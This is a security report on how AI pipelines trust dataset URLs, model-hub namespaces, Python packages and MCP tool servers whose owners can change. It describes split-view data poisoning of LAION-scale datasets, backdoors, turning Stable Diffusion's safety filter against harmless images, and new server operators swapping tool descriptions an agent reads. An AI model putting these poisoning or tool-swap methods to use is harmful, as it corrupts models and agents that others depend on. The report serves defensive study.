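# When the names AI pipelines trust change owners: dataset URLs, model hubs, packages and tool endpoints

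## How AI pipelines turn names into data, models and tools

An AI *pipeline* is the set of programs that collect training data, adapt a model and put it to work. Most pipelines use names to fetch much of what they need from other people's computers. In this report, a *name* is any identifier that a pipeline uses to fetch something, such as a web address, the path of a model on a sharing site, the name of a software package or the address of an online tool. *Resolution* is the series of steps by which software turns a name into a file or a service.

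A name can change owners when a company stops paying for its domain, a research group deletes its account, or a volunteer gives a project away. Pipelines that rely on the name often keep using it, and the new owner then decides what they receive. The possible harm depends on who assigns the name, who can change what it returns, and what the software checks before using the result.

Suppose a small team is building an assistant for birdwatchers that must recognise birds in photographs and advise on whether the weather suits an outing. The team needs a large set of captioned images, a ready-made image model to adapt, some Python software and a source of forecasts. The services and default settings in this example are real.

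### Images from a list of addresses

For the images, the team uses LAION-5B, a dataset from the non-profit research organisation LAION. Each of its roughly five billion entries gives the web address of an image and the text that accompanied it on a web page, but not the image itself. LAION's *Questions, answered* calls the organisation's datasets "simply indexes to the internet". LAION fetched the images to score how well each matched its text and then discarded them, so anyone who wants to train on them has to fetch them again.

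Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, attribute the practice of publishing lists of addresses instead of pictures to storage costs, privacy and copyright. A full download of LAION-5B took ten machines seven days and filled 240 terabytes, according to the page for the popular download program *img2dataset* on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. When people ask LAION to remove a picture on copyright grounds, it replies that it holds no pictures and refers them to the site that hosts the file. Under European privacy law, people whose face or name appears in an entry can ask LAION to delete the entry. LAION cannot recall old releases that already circulate on file-sharing networks, so a list can stay in use with all its original addresses.

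Carlini and colleagues write such a dataset as a set of pairs (url_i, c_i), for i from 1 to N, where c_i is the caption or label. The maintainers collected the image behind url_i at time t_i, and a user downloads it at time t_i′ > t_i, which can be years later. The list fixes the address and the caption but not the image, which can change between those two times.

Whoever runs the web server at images.example.org decides which file sits at images.example.org/heron.jpg. The holder of the domain, example.org, leases it through a registrar, a company that handles registrations under the rules of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. ICANN's *FAQs for Registrants* (2018) give the usual term as one to ten years, after which the holder must renew. The registrar has to send reminders about a month and about a week before the term ends. If the registrar deletes a lapsed domain, the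 former holder has 30 days to redeem it. Five days of pending deletion follow, and then anyone can register the domain, first come, first served. The new holder controls every address under it, including the one for heron.jpg.

A team that trains on the result risks *data poisoning*, in which someone alters part of the training data so that the finished model makes errors the attacker has chosen. The attacker may want the model to mislabel one particular picture, or may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some attacks worked by altering only 0.001% of the data, which would be 4,000 pictures in a set of 400 million. They call it *split-view poisoning* when the content at a listed address changes after the dataset's makers have looked at it.

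The team downloads its images with img2dataset, the program that LAION suggests. The program requests each address on the list, resizes the picture to 256 by 256 pixels and stores it with its caption. It also computes a *content hash*, a short fingerprint of the file's bytes that changes if the bytes change. By default, it only records this hash. Users can switch on an option to compare it with the hash of the original image, which LAION-5B supplies for this purpose, but according to the PyPI page, the comparison also rejects some good images that websites have altered slightly. With the default settings, a picture gets into the training set if the server answers within ten seconds, sends a readable image and attaches no header that opts out of AI use or indexing. A stranger's picture on a re-registered domain can meet all of those conditions.

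### A model from a hub

Training an image model from scratch is expensive, so the team starts from one that somebody else has published on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Each model there has a two-part name, Author/ModelName. The first part, the *namespace*, is the name of the user or organisation account that owns the model, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Whoever opens the account chooses its name, provided no existing account has it.

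The name points to a repository, a folder of files with a full history of changes. The owner can replace the files at any time, and so can every member with write permission if the owner is an organisation. Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* warns that deleting a repository is irreversible, but when Unit 42 examined the platform, anyone could register the namespace of a deleted account.

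Owners can also move a model. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, a user can rename a repository or transfer it to an organisation where they have write rights, and an administrator can move one between organisations with sufficient rights in both. Users who want to transfer a repository directly to another user have to contact the company. After a move, the platform redirects requests for the old path to the new one, so old code keeps working without visible interruption, at least until someone else registers the old namespace.

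GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, usually redirects requests for a renamed repository to its new name, but it does not do this for a repository that hosts an "action", a ready-made step for automated builds. If the owner renames one, any build that uses the old name fails with an error. This is inconvenient, but it makes developers aware that the name has changed, which a redirect would not do.

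According to Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub*, a request that gives only a model's name returns the latest version on the repository's main branch. The developer can add a "revision" to request something else, such as the identifier of one saved state of the folder. A *pin* is a reference to one fixed version instead of whatever is newest under the name. The revision is optional, and much example code omits it. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* also describes a command that verifies the checksums of files already on the user's disk, but lists it as a separate step. A bare name doesn't specify which account holder the developer had in mind, so the request is the same even if the namespace has passed to another person.

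Some model files contain only numbers, but others can run code when a program opens them. Many older files use pickle, Python's format for saving objects, and a loader that reads a pickle without restrictions may execute functions that the file specifies. A repository may also include Python code that defines the model, which the developer's machine runs if the settings permit it. The newer safetensors format holds only numerical data and a description of its layout, so using it avoids the risk from pickle, but any accompanying code remains a risk.

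### A Python package

The team made the third fetch first, because it had to install img2dataset before it could download any pictures. It typed "pip install img2dataset". Pip is Python's standard installer, and img2dataset is the name of an entry in PyPI, the Python Package Index. PyPI is a *registry*, a service that records who holds each name and distributes what the holders publish. The first account to publish under an unclaimed name gets it. The project's maintainers can then release new versions, and an install command that doesn't specify a version normally takes the newest one that suits the machine.

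PyPI does not let maintainers change the files of a published version. If the team pins the package by requesting img2dataset==1.47.0, it will not receive a later owner's new release. According to the pip guide that Debian distributes, the team still has to trust the registry and the authorities that issue the certificates websites use to prove their identity.

pip's *Secure installs* states that the installer performs no checks against remote tampering unless the user asks for them, and that installation can run arbitrary code from the package. A package that arrives as source code may need to be built first, which pip does by running the package's own build instructions. A ready-built package avoids this step, but its code still runs when the team's program imports it, with whatever access to files and passwords the program has.

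PyPI sends a hash with each download link, and pip compares it with the file. This catches files corrupted in transit, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest source, because the hash comes from the same place as the file. For that protection, the team would have to keep its own list of hashes. By default, pip would then require a hash for every package in the installation, including img2dataset's dependencies. Each dependency is another name with another owner, whom the team has probably never heard of.

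A hash identifies a file's bytes but not their author. A publisher computes a *signature* from the file with a secret key, and others can check it with the matching public key. The signature ties the file to the holder of the key, whichever website delivered it.

### A tool that an agent calls

The finished assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that can act through other software. It gets its forecasts from somebody else's server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. MCP is already widely used. When its developers announced the current version in July, they reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

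A remote tool server can have two names. The agent's software reaches it at a web address such as weather.example.com/mcp, since Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) specifies a single endpoint for each server. The server may also be listed in the MCP Registry, a public catalogue still in preview, under a name such as com.example/weather or io.github.alice/weather-server. According to the Model Context Protocol site, the first form belongs to whoever can prove control of the domain example.com, and the second to the holder of the GitHub account "alice". Both therefore depend on an older kind of name, a leased domain or a user account, which can pass to someone else in several ways.

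The registry checks that a publisher controls its namespace but, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, does not verify that the publisher controls the web address in the listing. Two publishers can therefore list the same address under different names. An entry for com.example/weather is good evidence of who wrote the listing, but not of who runs the server.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how a model finds and uses tools through a client, the program around the model. The client sends the server a tools/list request. The server returns the tools it currently offers, each with a name such as get_weather, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the inputs it accepts. The client can then show these to the model. When a user asks for Saturday morning's forecast, the model selects get_weather, the client sends a tools/call request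 with the location, and the server returns the forecast as text for the model to read.

The server's operator controls both the tool list and the answers. The standard explicitly allows the list to change over time. A server that supports change notices should send them to subscribed clients, and clients may cache the list for a period the server suggests (five minutes in the specification's example). The server's address can stay the same, so a new operator can offer an agent new tools, or the old tools with new descriptions, without anyone changing the agent's configuration.

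If a server has declared the format of its answers, the client should check that they match it. This would catch a temperature written as a word but not an incorrect temperature. Servers can also attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves, and clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) described this as a compromise in which every annotation is a hint and each client decides how much weight to give it based on its information about the server. That information may date from a previous owner. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a tool call, so an application can follow the protocol without asking anyone.

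Pins and hashes can check less here than in the other three fetches. The team could store a hash of the tool's description and stop the agent if the wording changed. But the forecast is new each time, so it has no known hash to match, and the program that produces it runs on a machine the team cannot inspect.

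## What it means for a trusted name to change owners

Each of the birdwatching team's four fetches relies on a judgement somebody made earlier. LAION scored a picture against its caption, or a developer chose a model because a respected group had published it, and from then on the software just used the name. Security researchers have developed terms for what can happen when an internet domain later changes owners, and these terms fit accounts on a model hub or a package registry just as well.

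### Ownership periods, residual trust and stale links

An *ownership period* is the time during which one party continuously controls a name. Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, call it an "ownership epoch" and define it for the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that computers use to look up domains. Because the definition depends on control, a holder who moves a domain to another registrar is still in the same period, and a period can end with no change in the public record if somebody buys the company that holds the domain.

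*Residual trust is* the trust that users and software still place in a name after the owner who earned it has gone. Lever, Walls and colleagues introduced the term in *Domain-Z* (2016) for the "historical reputation of a domain", which passes to the next owner even if nobody intends it to. They point out that this reputation can also be bad. If criminals once used a domain to control infected computers, its next owner may receive messages from those computers.

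For software, trusting a name means sending requests to it and acting on the answers, so researchers can measure the trust that remains after a name changes owners by counting requests. In *Domains Do Change Their Spots*, Miramirkhani and colleagues spent $1,464.64 to re-register 201 lapsed domains, most of them chosen for heavy past traffic. Over four months, their servers logged 650,737,621 requests from about 5.5 million internet addresses. The researchers also ran servers with no domain attached, to identify visits from bots that scan the whole internet. They judged that most of the 201 domains posed no great security risk. But a few had belonged to services that other software still contacted, such as an interface that received statistics from many universities about their computer labs. The traffic did not reliably fade over the four months.

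A *stale link* is a reference or permission made in one ownership period that still works in the next. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues use the term "zombie linkage" for stale links that are formal permissions. For example, Maven Central, a public repository of Java packages, gives the right to publish under com.example to whoever proves control of example.com. If the domain lapses, the old owner can still publish under that name, and the domain's next owner can obtain the same right. A URL in an image dataset is a looser kind of stale link, since nobody granted a permission, but it can also remain in use after the judgement that put it there no longer applies.

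A stranger who re-registers a lapsed domain can also gain control of the former owner's internet addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the network. In *The Abandoned Side of the Internet*, Schlamp, Gustafsson and colleagues (2014) studied blocks of these addresses. Regional registries list the holder of each block in a public database, and network providers often accept control of a listed email address as proof of ownership. In the LinkTel incident, a company stopped operating and its domain lapsed. A stranger re-registered the domain, which gave him the company's email addresses, and a provider then connected the company's blocks to the internet for him. The blocks carried spam for months. When the owner revived the business and complained, the provider at first refused to act because the owner could not disprove the stranger's claim.

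Schlamp and colleagues concluded that an attacker needs a resource that its holder has evidently abandoned, and a way to impersonate that holder. They searched the European registry's database for holders whose domains had lapsed. Of the 65 groups of records they found, 52 had shown some activity within the previous three months. An organisation can therefore let a domain lapse while it is still running.

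### The argument and its weak points

The risk to a pipeline rests on three premises:

1. The pipeline accepts whatever the name returns.
2. The name's current owner decides what it returns.
3. Ownership can pass to an unvetted party without the pipeline noticing.

If all three premises hold for a name, the pipeline can accept material from someone nobody vetted. The premises don't establish how often this happens, and all three may hold even when the buyer is honest and does no harm. Because the conclusion depends on all three, a defence only has to make one of them false. Each premise fails at least partly in some real systems.

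Premise 1 fails when the client checks the content. For example, browsers support Subresource Integrity, which lets a web developer write a script's expected hash beside its address. The browser rejects a file with any other hash, whoever owns the domain. This works well for a file that never changes, but if a service sends different code to different browsers, the developer has to keep an approved hash for every legitimate variant, which few will do.

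Signatures can verify content that changes, provided users have the right key and heed the warnings. Lever and colleagues describe an unofficial archive of multimedia software for Debian Linux. Its operator moved to a new domain at the request of Debian's maintainers and later let the old one lapse, and someone unknown to the Debian community registered it. Many machines still listed the old address as a source of updates, so the new owner could have offered them replacements for even core system software. Debian's software could check signatures, but some users had never installed a key for the archive and others might have ignored the warning. The maintainers had to ask people to delete the address by hand.

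An encrypted connection can't replace either check. A browser's padlock shows that the connection is to whoever controls the domain now, and a new owner can get a certificate as easily as the old one could. So and colleagues note that browsers once had a feature that would have detected a change in a site's public key. Browser makers dropped it because it was hard to use and a mistake could make a site unusable.

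Premise 2 partly fails when a registry forbids owners to overwrite what they have published, as PyPI and Maven Central do. A new owner can still add versions, so the rule protects only teams that have pinned an exact version, and only until they upgrade. The rule also prevents an honest new owner of a Maven namespace from removing packages that a previous owner left there.

The strongest objection to premise 3 is that a platform can bar everyone from claiming a name after its owner deletes it. This would prevent re-registration on that platform, though an owner could still sell or give away a live name. The domain system has no rule against registering a deleted name again.

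Platforms can also recheck who owns a domain. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that 15% of Maven Central's namespaces were stale, while a system that checks the domain at every use had no stale links. But a recheck only confirms that a link matches the domain's present owner, so someone who trusted the previous owner will still be sent to the new one.

An owner might also notice a lapse in time, because the redemption period is meant to cause an outage before anyone else can register the domain. Lever and colleagues describe how this failed for Benedictine University in the United States. In 2012 a company that answered some of the directory queries for the university's domain let its own domain lapse. The university had other directory servers, so there was no visible outage to warn it. A marketing company bought the lapsed domain, and some of the traffic meant for the university,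 including email, began to go to an advertising site.

Even a complete outage can go unnoticed. Infoblox, a company that sells DNS security products, describes a startup whose domain delivered marketing content to major media websites. A larger company bought the startup and the domain lapsed, but the websites kept requesting files from it, and the requests failed for years. In February 2026, a group that Infoblox tracks registered the domain and started sending the websites' visitors to malware.

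### Attacks that look similar

An attacker can get harmful material into a pipeline without taking over a trusted name by registering a *lookalike name*. *North Korea-Linked npm Packages Mimic Rollup Polyfills to Steal Developer Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes packages on the JavaScript registry npm that copied a genuine project's description and had names very similar to its own. A developer can avoid such packages by comparing names carefully, but this does not help when a genuine name has a new owner, because the spelling is correct.

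When an attacker uses a *stolen account*, the rightful owner still holds the name and may regain control. In 2023 an attacker took over the npm account of a former employee of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, and published malicious versions of a Ledger library. *North Korean Hackers Publish 108 Malicious Packages and Extensions in PolinRider Campaign* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes attackers doing the same on a larger scale. A change of ownership in one name can also lead to the theft of another, since someone who re-registers the domain of a maintainer's old email address may be able to reset the maintainer's password.

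Sometimes a package's existing owner turns malicious. cside's *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026) gives the example of node-ipc, whose maintainer added code in 2022 meant to overwrite files on computers in certain places. Monitoring for new owners would not have caught this, but pinning an earlier version would have kept a team safe.

Finally, an AI model may supply a *name that nobody has owned*. A model asked for the address of a bank's business portal may give a plausible domain that does not exist, which a criminal can then register. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, is a large study of this problem. The researchers chose 913 well-known brands and had an AI agent write 685,339 prompts about their websites and services. They gave the prompts to two small, inexpensive models released in April and June 2025, which they do not name. They ran each prompt at three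 "temperatures", settings that control how random a model's answers are.

The models produced 2.1 million different web addresses. Threat-intelligence systems had already marked 13,229 of them, or 0.61%, as malicious. Another 809,455 addresses, about 37%, were dead. Nearly half of these were made-up pages on real domains, and another 39.5% were made-up subdomains, such as billing.example.com under a genuine example.com. Strangers cannot normally register either kind. Only 10.8% of the dead addresses, about 87,630, were on domains that nobody had registered.

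The rate of dead addresses was 44.6% for one model and 27.5% for the other. Across randomness settings, the rate was highest at the most random, at 43.1%, but was still 34.6% at the most predictable. These figures do not describe ordinary use, because Unit 42 wrote the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise in a question. Newer or larger models may also do better. Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, which is hard to reconcile with 87,630 addresses on such domains, since each address has only one domain.

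Unit 42 monitored the unregistered domains to see whether anyone would register them. On March 8, 2026, both models invented addresses under a domain that resembled a national postal service's online marketplace. Somebody registered it 23 days later and used it to steal payment details. In another case, somebody registered the domain after 51 days, and the site offered a malicious Android app in the name of a postal service.

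The cases show that criminals register names that models also invent, but they are weaker evidence that criminals get the names from models. In the marketplace case, Unit 42 found traces of an AI coding assistant on the attacker's server, but these related to building the fake shop, not choosing the domain. The report also doesn't identify a victim who arrived through a chatbot. A person can easily think of adding "business" to a bank's name, and in one case somebody had registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such domains.

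Two of the study's six cases were re-registrations, so an invented name may have had an earlier owner. But trust in an invented name comes from the model that suggested it, while trust in a name that has changed hands comes from its former owner's reputation. Pinning helps only with names that have changed hands, because an invented name has no good earlier version to pin.

### Testing the definition

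Polyfill.io is the best-documented case of a trusted name changing owners, although the domain had not lapsed. It provided *polyfills*, small pieces of JavaScript that add missing features to older browsers. A website included one line pointing to the service, which, according to Willison (2024), tailored the code to each visitor's browser.

Andrew Betts built polyfill.io at the Financial Times in 2014. According to cside, the newspaper handed the project to its long-time maintainer, Jake Champion, around 2023. That was already a change of owner, but users had reason to trust Champion. In February 2024 the domain and its GitHub account went to Funnull, which the web infrastructure company Cloudflare described as relatively unknown and without a track record for such a project. Funnull bought the names and the code but acquired no staff who might have carried on as before.

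Betts publicly told websites to remove the service at once. Cloudflare set up a safe copy and warned that every site with the old link now depended on Funnull. In June, the security company Sansec found that the service was sending some mobile visitors to a betting site. Sansec also reported in *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) that the malicious code stayed inactive when it detected a site administrator. The registrar suspended the domain on June 27.

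The "100K" in that title is probably far too low. cside, which sells monitoring for web scripts, says the figure came from a search tool that stops at 100,000 results by default, and that a search without the limit found more than 490,000 sites. Censys' *Polyfill.io Supply Chain Attack* (2024) counted 384,773 hosts that still referred to the service on July 2, five days after the suspension.

The sale fits all three premises. Sites accepted the code, Funnull decided what the code was, and browsers made the same request as before. Anyone who followed the news could have acted on the change of owner, but no browser or web server did so automatically. Few people knew much about the buyer. In 2025 the American government imposed sanctions on Funnull for supporting online investment scams. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator* adds that in 2024 the company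 bought and maliciously altered code used by web developers. That description matches this case, though the announcement does not name polyfill.io.

Many pages still linked to polyfill.io after the domain was suspended. On May 18, 2026, a search found 61,593 pages containing polyfill.io, according to cside. A few days later the domain moved to another registrar and became active again, and visitors to sites with the old link began to see a login box. Trend Micro's *「polyfill.io問題」再燃に学ぶサプライチェーンセキュリティ* (2026) says it is unclear whether the owner is the same as in 2024.

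Janert, who owned one of the affected sites, explains in *The polyfill.io Sign-In Phishing Incident* that the polyfill.io link came from the recommended instructions for MathJax, a program that displays formulas on web pages. Janert had copied those instructions in 2022. Four years later, the site's readers were being asked for a password, although nothing else about the site had changed.

If a buyer acquires a whole company, the domain's registered holder may stay the same, but someone else now decides what the name returns. By the test of control, a new ownership period has begun. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues mention an attacker who bought the company that made a plug-in for the website software WordPress, with more than 20,000 active installations, and published new versions with a backdoor. Nothing had expired, so a system that checked only for lapsed registrations would have missed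 the change.

A volunteer project that takes on a new maintainer is harder to classify. In 2018 a new maintainer of the JavaScript package event-stream added a malicious dependency aimed at a cryptocurrency wallet. This was a change of ownership if the earlier maintainer had given up control, but if the two shared control, the first period of ownership had not ended and the newcomer was closer to a malicious insider. Users faced the same danger either way. The most workable rule is that a period ends when the person users trusted can no longer overrule the newcomer, but a registry's public records may not show when that happens.

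If a domain lapses and its owner recovers it before anyone else controls it, the ownership period is unbroken. The makers of GIMP, a free image editor, once forgot to renew gimp.org. Lever and colleagues report that users noticed the outage after some days and the project recovered the domain within the grace period. If a stranger had held it for even a week, there would have been three ownership periods, and anything downloaded during the second would have been suspect even after the original owner recovered the domain.

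### How often domains change hands

Infoblox counted about 65,000 domain re-registrations a day in the first half of 2026, or nearly 12 million in total. About 50,400 a day were in generic top-level domains, such as .com and .org, where they made up almost a fifth of all new registrations. Infoblox has a commercial interest in the subject. It also once let one of its own internal domains lapse, and the new owner asked for $40,000 to return it.

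The count includes a domain only if it reappears with a new creation date after an earlier registration. A domain sold before deletion usually keeps its original date, so the count misses sales like that of polyfill.io. *Game of Registrars* found in 2017 that some registrars sell their customers' expired domains before releasing them, and the count misses many of these sales too. Many national registries do not publish creation dates. The true number of ownership changes is therefore probably higher than 65,000 a day.

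Most of the buyers are not known to be criminals. In *Used domain names are valuable*, SIDN, which runs the Dutch national domain .nl, describes the quick re-registration of dropped names as a legitimate activity that usually has an honest motive. Infoblox could not determine how many of the domains went to people who wanted to use them and how many to investors hoping to resell them.

In *Echoes of the Past*, presented at the MADWeb workshop in February 2026, Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues looked at what new owners put on re-registered domains. They found about 1.5 million re-registrations over 32 days in July and August 2025, or 46,600 a day. Infoblox's business customers looked up roughly 66,000 of these domains. Existing threat lists and the researchers' own classifier, trained on 2,000 websites that a security professional had labelled by hand, together marked 9,171 of the domains customers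 looked up, or 13.9%, as malicious.

The paper's daily total of re-registrations is close to Infoblox's but does not independently confirm it, because the paper uses Infoblox data and Infoblox employees helped write it. The paper puts re-registrations at only 1% of all registrations, while Infoblox puts them at 20%. This difference must come mainly from what each source counts as a registration, since the paper's figures imply about 4.5 million registrations a day and Infoblox's imply roughly 250,000 in the generic domains.

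The 13.9% rate may not be unusually high, because new domains are often malicious too. Rose and Aaron (2026), in *Submission of Interisle research report*, told ICANN that security providers had already blocklisted 10% of generic domains registered in 2025. The two studies define a malicious domain differently, so the gap between their figures is weak evidence of whether re-registered domains are worse than average. Gambling sites made up 3,039 of the 3,841 malicious domains that the classifier added to the existing lists, and most pipelines would not run anything from those sites.

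The danger is concentrated in a few names. About 80% of the newly identified malicious domains received about a hundred queries or fewer. One received more than 2.2 million, from 1,121 of Infoblox's customers. It had once served style sheets and scripts to other websites, and many of them still requested files from it through thousands of subdomains. Its new owner was redirecting the requests to a site for unauthorised downloads from a social network.

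## Dataset URLs whose domains expire

The counts of re-registered domains cover the whole web, and AI pipelines will never contact most of those domains. A team that trains on an image list such as LAION-5B is exposed only through the domains on the list. Carlini and colleagues counted how many of those domains had lapsed, measured how many people still fetched pictures from them, and trained a model on altered pictures to see what someone who bought the domains could achieve. Their study, carried out in 2022 and 2023 and presented in its final version at a security conference in 2024, is still the main evidence on the subject.

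The assumed attacker has little money and no inside knowledge, but can read the published list. This attacker can't edit the captions or add or remove addresses, but can carry out split-view poisoning by buying a lapsed domain on the list. The buyer doesn't need to know when a download will happen, because whoever holds the domain controls what it serves from then on. People who downloaded their copy before the domain changed hands are safe.

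### How much of a dataset a stranger could buy

The researchers used two distant data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups showed that it did not exist. They called it buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale, but excluded domains that speculators already held because these tend to be expensive and slow to buy. They estimated how many pictures someone could control by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most pictures per dollar.

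| Dataset | Year | Pictures (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
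| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

The percentages are small, but most of the datasets are very large. The first three rows together make up LAION-5B, and about 24 million of its 5.9 billion addresses were on expired domains. An attacker could have bought control of at least 200,000 pictures in LAION-400M for $1,000. At the prices Google Domains charged in July 2023, $60 a year would have been enough to control 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 pictures) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

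Dead links are much more common than expired domains. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reports an attempt to download images from LAION-5B in which about 10% of the links did not work. Most of these were probably on domains that still had an owner, who had deleted or moved the file. A stranger can't take over such a link by registering its domain.

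Older lists tend to be more exposed, because domains keep lapsing while the list stays the same. PubFig, a small collection of celebrity faces, is the oldest of the ten datasets and had the largest share of pictures on expired domains. But COYO-700M had a larger share than CC3M, which came out four years earlier, so the kind of website a dataset draws on probably matters too.

COYO-700M also shows that a dataset can be vulnerable on the day it is released. It came out on August 30, 2022, while the researchers were writing their paper, and they checked it that day. For less than $1,000, someone could already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images, or roughly 750,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the URLs, and some of the domains they visited first had expired before the release.

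The table understates how many domains had changed hands. If a stranger had already re-registered a domain and put up a website, the lookups found a working domain, so the researchers did not count it as expired. A repeat of the survey today would miss even more of these domains, since buyers have had four more years to claim the ones that were free in 2022.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for training sets since then. The researchers themselves added three datasets from 2023, each with between 0.09% and 0.24% of its images on expired domains.

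People still publish image datasets as lists of URLs. One example is DataComp CommonPool, a follow-up to LAION-5B. Its makers say it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025). LAION has also issued a cleaned edition of its own list, Re-LAION-5B. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that this edition has about 5.5 billion pairs and that LAION removed 2,236 links by matching them against records of known illegal material. This matching would not detect a domain that had only changed owners.

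### Who still downloads the pictures

By 2022 many of these lists were years old, and everyone who wanted the pictures might have already downloaded them. To find out, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets. Three were the available domains that had hosted the most pictures, and three were chosen at random.

The study's servers logged each request and returned "not found" for every picture. Download programs skip a picture when they get that response, so the study added nothing to anyone's training data. The home page of each domain explained the research and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but no former owner got in touch.

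The servers received about 15 million requests a month, many from crawlers and visitors with no connection to the datasets. The researchers therefore counted an internet address as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on their six domains, including at least one from each. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for listed pictures. For CC3M, 2,401 addresses requested pictures in an average month, and 64 met both conditions. The paper's summary table gives a lower figure for CC3M, at least 29 downloads a month, with no explanation of the difference.

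Probably few of these were false alarms. The addresses in the lists are in random order, yet most of the downloaders requested pictures in that order, which someone browsing the web would have no reason to do. About 77% of the traffic also carried the identifying label of img2dataset, the program that the birdwatching team used. Some downloaders finished within hours, and others took weeks.

The method probably missed many real downloads. If a team split a download across several machines, each machine might have requested too few pictures to count. People who wanted only part of a dataset might also have requested too few, and this turned out to be the usual way of using the largest datasets. For example, many people take a smaller selection from LAION-2B-en, such as LAION-Aesthetics. This helps explain why the researchers logged only two to seven full downloads a month for each part of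 LAION-5B.

In total, the researchers logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The paper gives the study's length as six months in one place and twelve in another, so the monthly average was at least 130 downloads if it ran for six months, or 67 if it ran for twelve. The logs don't show who the downloaders were or whether they trained anything with the pictures.

### What a thousand altered pictures can do

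To measure the effect on a model, the researchers altered pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an OpenCLIP model on it. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, a model that learns to turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers so that a picture and its caption end up close together. To classify a new picture, a program compares its numbers with those of several possible labels and picks the closest.

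In the first test, the researchers tried to make the model mislabel particular pictures. They chose ten labels, such as "apple", and an unrelated picture for each. For each label, they found 1,000 entries whose captions contained it and whose images were on buyable domains. They replaced those images with the unrelated picture and left the captions unchanged. After training, the model gave six of the ten pictures the wrong label.

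The second test targeted the safety filter distributed with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter uses CLIP to decide whether a picture is unsuitable for general viewing. The researchers took ten harmless pictures and used each to replace 1,000 images that LAION had marked as unsafe. The success rate for making the filter reject the harmless pictures is above 90% in the main text but 90% in the appendix, which would be nine of the ten.

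One thousand pictures are 0.00025% of LAION-400M. Because training is expensive, the researchers tested all twenty attacks on a single model, which may have been trained on up to 20,000 altered pictures, or about 0.005% of the data. Earlier experiments on this kind of model used about 3 million pictures and let the attacker write the captions. The new result showed that an attack could work on a dataset more than a hundred times larger, with captions that other people had written.

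The success rates are rough because they come from one trained model and only ten targets for each goal. The researchers also chose labels that appeared often in captions on cheap domains. An attacker who wanted the birdwatching assistant to misidentify one rare heron might not find 1,000 suitable captions on such domains. The researchers also tested the model without further training, but the birdwatching team would train it on more pictures for its own task, which could weaken the effect.

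The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-Aesthetics, but *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers have since become cautious about disclosing their training data, so outsiders can't easily tell how much current image models depend on LAION. A domain that lapsed last month doesn't endanger a company that saved the pictures years ago. Six of the ten datasets now come with image hashes that can reveal a changed picture, though users have to choose to check them. The experiment is good evidence that the attack could have worked on an unchecked download in 2022, but it doesn't show how many models anyone has poisoned this way.

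The conference's reviewers made a different objection, that the attack works only where people have left out standard integrity checks and so does not reveal a flaw in any established defence. Carlini and colleagues accepted this but replied that the makers of every large dataset of the past decade had left out those checks, including three groups who published after the paper's first version. They compared the problem to well-known software bugs that still cause harm because programmers don't always use the remedy.

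### The search for real attacks

For years, anyone could have carried out this attack, so the researchers looked for signs that someone had. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and whose images had also changed.

They began with CC3M because they had the original images. Among domains hosting more than ten images, they found one that met their criteria when they compared images by appearance. A speculator had bought the domain, and its server answered every image request with an advertisement. The speculator probably had no interest in AI, but anyone who downloaded CC3M after the purchase could have received advertisements paired with the original images' captions.

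A stricter comparison, which detects any change to a file, also flagged two domains as having new owners when they still belonged to the original ones. The domain records had lapsed for a time, and the websites had saved their pictures in a different form.

LAION-400M was harder to search because so much of it had changed. The researchers had kept only the lists of numbers that CLIP had computed from the original pictures, which they compared with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, about nine months after the original version, 183 million pictures were measurably different, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed picture. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes. Some were for sale and many still had their original owners, but none looked malicious.

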